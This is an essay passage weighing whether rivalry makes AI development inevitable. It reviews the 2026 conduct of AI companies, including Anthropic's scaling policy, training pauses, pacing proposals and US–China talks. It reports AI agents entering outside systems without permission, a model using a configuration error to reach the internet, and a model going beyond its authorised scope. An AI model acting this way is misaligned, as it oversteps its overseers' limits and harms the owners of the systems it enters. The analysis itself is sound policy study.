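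In Dafoe's account, the societies that survive come to look designed for war and trade. For much of the past two centuries, strong states have needed large numbers of healthy, educated people. A natural extension is that if machines do the work and the fighting, rivalry no longer gives states that reason to look after people.

Critics can point out that pensioners in rich democracies get a large share of public spending because they vote, even though nobody needs their labour. Mechanize similarly argues that if the rich could easily abolish redistribution, they would already have done so. Drago replies that citizens have kept their share partly because they could threaten those in power, and that automated policing could take this ability away.

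Both he and *Water Above the Ocean* compare the danger to the one in states that live off natural resources, where rulers often neglect people they don't need to tax. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large oil fields there in 1969, and it put much of the oil money into a public fund. If the comparison holds, the outcome would depend partly on whether countries have strong institutions before they automate, even if full automation were certain.

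Another objection is that people with loyal AI advisers would notice what was happening and stop it. This might work if most people had such advisers and could act together. But loyal advisers don't remove the competition between the people they advise. An AI that is perfectly loyal to a chief executive may correctly tell her that her company will fail unless it dismisses its staff.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable

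Constructivists often treat talk of inevitability as a way of exercising power. The writer Evgeny Morozov uses the term "technological defeatism" for the belief that a technology is here to stay and people can only adapt. In his 2023 *New York Times* essay *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he connected enthusiasm for AGI with Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative to the market.

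Talk of inevitability can help bring about what it predicts. An engineer who thinks somebody else will automate her profession anyway may feel less responsible for helping, and a legislator who believes the same may not bother to write a law. In an assurance game, believing that everyone else will race is enough reason to race.

Drago says Mechanize needs engineers to believe in inevitability because talent is scarce. He cites reports that one researcher turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. He also argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. That doesn't follow, because someone can be sure that a railway will reach a town and still want to build it sooner, or to own it.

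*The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, found deterministic language in three texts from camps that agree on almost nothing else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity unless governments halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen writes that technology and free markets will bring abundance if regulators stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology and, in Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, treats further injustice as certain without radical reform.

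Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy, which makes other policies seem pointless. This uses the word "determinism" too loosely. MIRI thinks disaster is likely if governments keep following their present incentives, and asks them to do something else. That request would make little sense if MIRI thought nothing could change the outcome. The term fits Barnett and colleagues much better, since they think even a ban would only delay full automation.

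The study also covers only one text from each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They do cite earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that these descriptions reinforce themselves, because governments that have invested because of a promise then need it to come true.

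But showing that a belief is useful to powerful people doesn't show that it is false. Dafoe replies to the constructivists that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what they can change. If they work for changes that competition will cancel out, they waste effort that could have had a lasting effect elsewhere. For example, a campaign that persuades one company to give up automation may only send its customers to a rival, while a rule that binds all the companies could last.

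Mistaken fatalism is harmful too. If diplomats had treated Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries as inevitable, they would have had little reason to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

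## What AI companies and governments did under rivalry

In 2026 the leading AI companies warned that their systems were becoming dangerous while competing hard to build better ones. Their conduct that year is a test of how far rivals can restrain themselves.

If rivalry determines what companies and governments do, we would expect their restraint to be brief, to come mostly after damaging incidents, and either to depend on what rivals do or to be abandoned as rivals catch up. If deliberate choice determines it, we would expect some of them to accept real losses while rivals carry on, or to change the rules for everyone.

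A single year is long enough to show vicarious selection, in which companies adapt in advance to a defeat they expect, but too short to show careful companies falling behind until they disappear. Rivalry and deliberate choice also predict some of the same behavior, since a company might end a pause after two weeks because it fears its rivals or because it has fixed the problem.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

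Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. In it, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches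 its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up its promise because of a contest it expected rather than one it had lost, which makes the policy an unusually clear company record of vicarious selection.

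In place of the old promise, the policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
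| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of three commitments related to competitors. The first lapses as rivals catch up, almost exactly as the rivalry account predicts. None of the three requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is where caution matters most according to race models. The first two require clear or strong evidence, so they also don't apply when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing.

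Many people had understood the old promise as binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety promises.

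The change has a reasonable defence. If the race is an assurance game, a promise to hold back when others do is the right kind to make, and it is more honest than an unconditional promise the company wouldn't keep. But such a promise only helps if competitors make similar ones and everyone can see whether the conditions hold, and neither was true in February 2026.

### Pauses after incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work afterwards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused for several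 weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

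| Restraint | What preceded it | Length | What the company gave up | What a rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An incident | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some training of its latest models | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a test model |
| Anthropic, August | Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI | Several weeks | Some training and outside tests | OpenAI paused some training too |
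| OpenAI, September | An incident | 11 days | Training of its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Indefinite | An October release | Google released new Gemini models |

Most of this fits the rivalry account. Three of the four cases followed an incident, and the pauses in training lasted weeks at most. But OpenAI stopped training its best models while its closest competitor released a new one, and there is no sign that it restarted because of that release. OpenAI said it restarted because it had finished the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had earlier found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

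OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It gave no figure. If the leading companies are about three months apart and none of the lost work could be made up later, the 11-day pause set OpenAI back by roughly an eighth of that gap.

Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI more, but it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and customers might not want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. A company with no rivals might have made the same decision.

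OpenAI announced the September pause within about a week, but it didn't disclose until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. For three weeks, a competitor relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect. NDTV Profit reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, but its competitors had the same difficulty with OpenAI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals stop sooner if they can quickly see whether the other has stopped, and a pause that ends in secret gives them little reason to trust the next one.

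Meta is a weaker example. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He used the delay to suggest that the industry didn't need to slow down, because companies could make such decisions individually. But people dispute whether companies can do this when they would lose their position, and Meta was not one of the two companies usually thought to be ahead.

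### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain by rivalry alone. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made satisfactory progress by January.

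Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to improve future models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month gap. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been training again since 1 October. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable commentary. Constantin adds that, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

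The delay also seems to go beyond what Anthropic's policy required. By Amodei's description, the company had no large lead, and it had no strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk. So neither of the policy's commitments to delay would have applied.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Version 3.0 defines such AI as a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. It recommends that companies with such models be able to stop even the best-resourced states from stealing the weights, but says Anthropic can't promise this alone. The November delay may therefore have been a small, voluntary version of the pause that the old policy would have required.

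There are several reasons not to make too much of Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Outsiders also can't check when pretraining would otherwise have begun. And spending the six weeks on security might preserve Anthropic's lead, because a rival who steals its weights gets the model without paying to develop it.

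### When caution pays

A company can be cautious because caution is good for business. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes something close to this as Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some recruits choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice themselves. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

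If he is right, competition selects for caution, and a company that holds back may be doing what rivalry rewards. That would be good news, but it wouldn't show that the company chose to act against competitive pressure. Competition can also reward only the practices that outsiders can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could give other companies a false impression of what matters.

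Investors may reward caution too. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. The shares rose by about 8 percent on the morning Anthropic announced the delay, according to a Reuters story cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But the essay announcing the delay also said Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs written with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Investors may have been buying Anthropic for its programming ability and ignoring the six-week delay.

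Fear of lawsuits gives companies another reason to hold back. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position would have good reason to stop and repair its systems even if it cared only about itself. Amodei wants to keep this legal pressure, and argues that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care.

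Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. A leader benefits most from rules that preserve the current ranking, but it also has the most to lose by stopping alone. The wish to protect a lead therefore explains the proposed rules better than it explains the six-week delay.

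Evidence that a company gave up more than it could expect to get back in reputation, recruits or avoided lawsuits would better support the case for deliberate choice, but none of the companies has published the figures needed to show this. In 2026, companies were able to hold back for some weeks despite rivalry, and none was driven out of the market. No company gave up a lead for good or tested how long it could wait.

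### Asking everyone to slow down

A company that would fall behind by waiting alone might still support a rule that makes everyone wait. In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" supported this idea, and in September Amodei used the phrase in an essay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the summer's incidents convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thinks an extra year or two could be very useful.

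He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside inspectors continuing access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

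Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if their aim is to reduce danger.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed about pacing and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would restrict the use of AI without slowing its development,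 and would do little about systems that companies use internally to build better systems.

The agreement was real but required little of the companies. Only Altman matched a specific commitment, and it was the one that slows a company least. Both companies then found that even this step put their trade secrets at risk. thezvi says that, for this reason, they have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee. Arms inspectors face the same conflict between access and secrecy.

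### Proposals for a speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to require pacing by law. He wants companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they sell it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models and could block those that pose unacceptable risks. The law would also require embedded evaluators and set safety standards that rise with a model's capability. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.

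The waiting period is the most direct attempt in these proposals to change the order of events, because it gives people time to study a model before that model helps make another. Its effect depends on how quickly AI can build its successor. The table shows how many generations a company could produce in a year if no work on the next model could begin until the waiting period ended.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
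|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 37 | 15 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would make little difference at the slowest of these rates. The longer waits would matter a great deal if AI research became very fast, since a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year. In practice the effect would be smaller, because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait. Companies might also split one large improvement into several, each too small to trigger the rule.

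A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Shared standards would prevent cautious companies from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

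A threshold needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 100 each time has a perplexity of 100. But models break text into pieces in different ways, so two models that predict text equally well can have different perplexities. For example, a model that splits each of those words into two pieces, and gives each correct piece a probability of 1 in 10, has a perplexity of 10.

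Researchers can correct for this difference if they know how each company calculates its figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its progress on the measure, but outsiders can't verify the numbers because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

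Critics object from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says much about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks rules for companies that can afford many lawyers will let incumbents keep others out. Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further than Amodei, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

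The proposals are only weak evidence for the choice account, because a company loses nothing by asking for a law that doesn't pass. They are better evidence that each company would accept a limit, or says it would, if the limit also bound the other companies.

### The White House accord and the law

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

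The accord covers nearly all the leading American companies, which no single company's pledge can do. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that expects to fall behind can drop it, as Anthropic dropped its own pledge in February. It also sets no limit on pace, so a company can keep every promise in it and still develop AI as fast as before.

State law is narrower but binding. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in November, so the law probably works mostly through publicity. New York's RAISE Act, which has broadly similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

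Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi cites this as a sign that a company may prepare one document for the law and another for its real decisions. The separation makes sense, since a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework will be careful about what it puts there. But it also means the law may not enforce the most ambitious promises.

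The European Union's AI Act applies to companies from any country that sell models in Europe. It requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A rule like this can make a careless strategy unprofitable without requiring any company to give up the market. It suits models that a company keeps for its own researchers less well, which is why Amodei's proposals cover training and internal use.

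Competition has already weakened some of these efforts. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as some hiring software, until December 2027 or August 2028, partly because of worries about European competitiveness. The duties on makers of general models are separate. In the United States, some Republicans tried in 2025 to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Supporters argued that a patchwork of rules would help China, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

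The states and the EU have therefore changed the rules on disclosure and risk management, as the choice account predicts, but they have not yet changed the rules on the speed of AI development. As of early December 2026, neither the five principles proposed in an essay nor the ban proposed in a bill had become law.

### Whether China is in the same race

American officials often justify developing AI quickly by pointing to China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and compares the effort to the space race. Most of the plan deals with data centres, exports, deregulation and adoption, and much less of it deals with superintelligence.

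China's published policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on being first to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. The State Council's ambitious "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China also proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI that year.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. He thinks American talk of such a race could start one by persuading both governments that cooperating is too risky.

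The distinction affects how much a country loses by holding back. A country that adopts AI in its factories six months after a rival loses six months of extra output. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, a country that is six months behind could lose everything. A government that mistakes the first situation for the second will accept far too much risk, as the United States did when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

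The opposing case is also serious. Published plans don't reveal secret ones, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against trusting what a government says in public. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has described artificial general intelligence as its goal, and the chief executive of Alibaba, also Chinese, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. China's government could quickly adopt these goals if it came to think the technology was within reach. AI that finds software flaws or guides drones also matters in a war, whether or not anybody builds superintelligence.

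Amodei accepts much of this case even though he wants to slow down. He thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he won't accept a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies.

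By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going at the same rate, a single six-week American delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a rule that halved the rate of American progress would use up all of it in one to two years. Supporters of racing are therefore right that a permanent limit on one side's progress would eventually matter.

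But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. His argument is stronger if Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, as the concern about distillation implies. It is weaker if Chinese companies have almost caught up, because they would soon have nobody left to copy and may have learned to advance on their own.

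Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls is also hard for Beijing to accept. Alberto relays the complaint that Amodei's September essay followed a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. The controls may preserve the lead that makes American companies willing to slow down, but China can see them as evidence that the United States is still trying to win.

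### The US–China dialogue

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two governments had not fully agreed on its subject.

If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese network, a quick message through an incident channel might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds or let either one check the other's data centres, so it provides little of the assurance that would make a slowdown safe.

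*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a possible deal with that assurance. The United States and China would ban runaway self-improvement and publish their AI research. Each would regulate its own companies while the other verified the results. The plan would postpone superintelligence until 2040. They think this is technically feasible because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data centre.

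The hardest problem is what happens if the deal fails. Computing power would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so a race that restarted several years later might have ten or a hundred times as much of it and go faster than the original. The plan is to destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. Each government would have to believe that the other would do this, at the moment when trust had collapsed. The plan puts the chance of such a deal at 5 to 20 percent.
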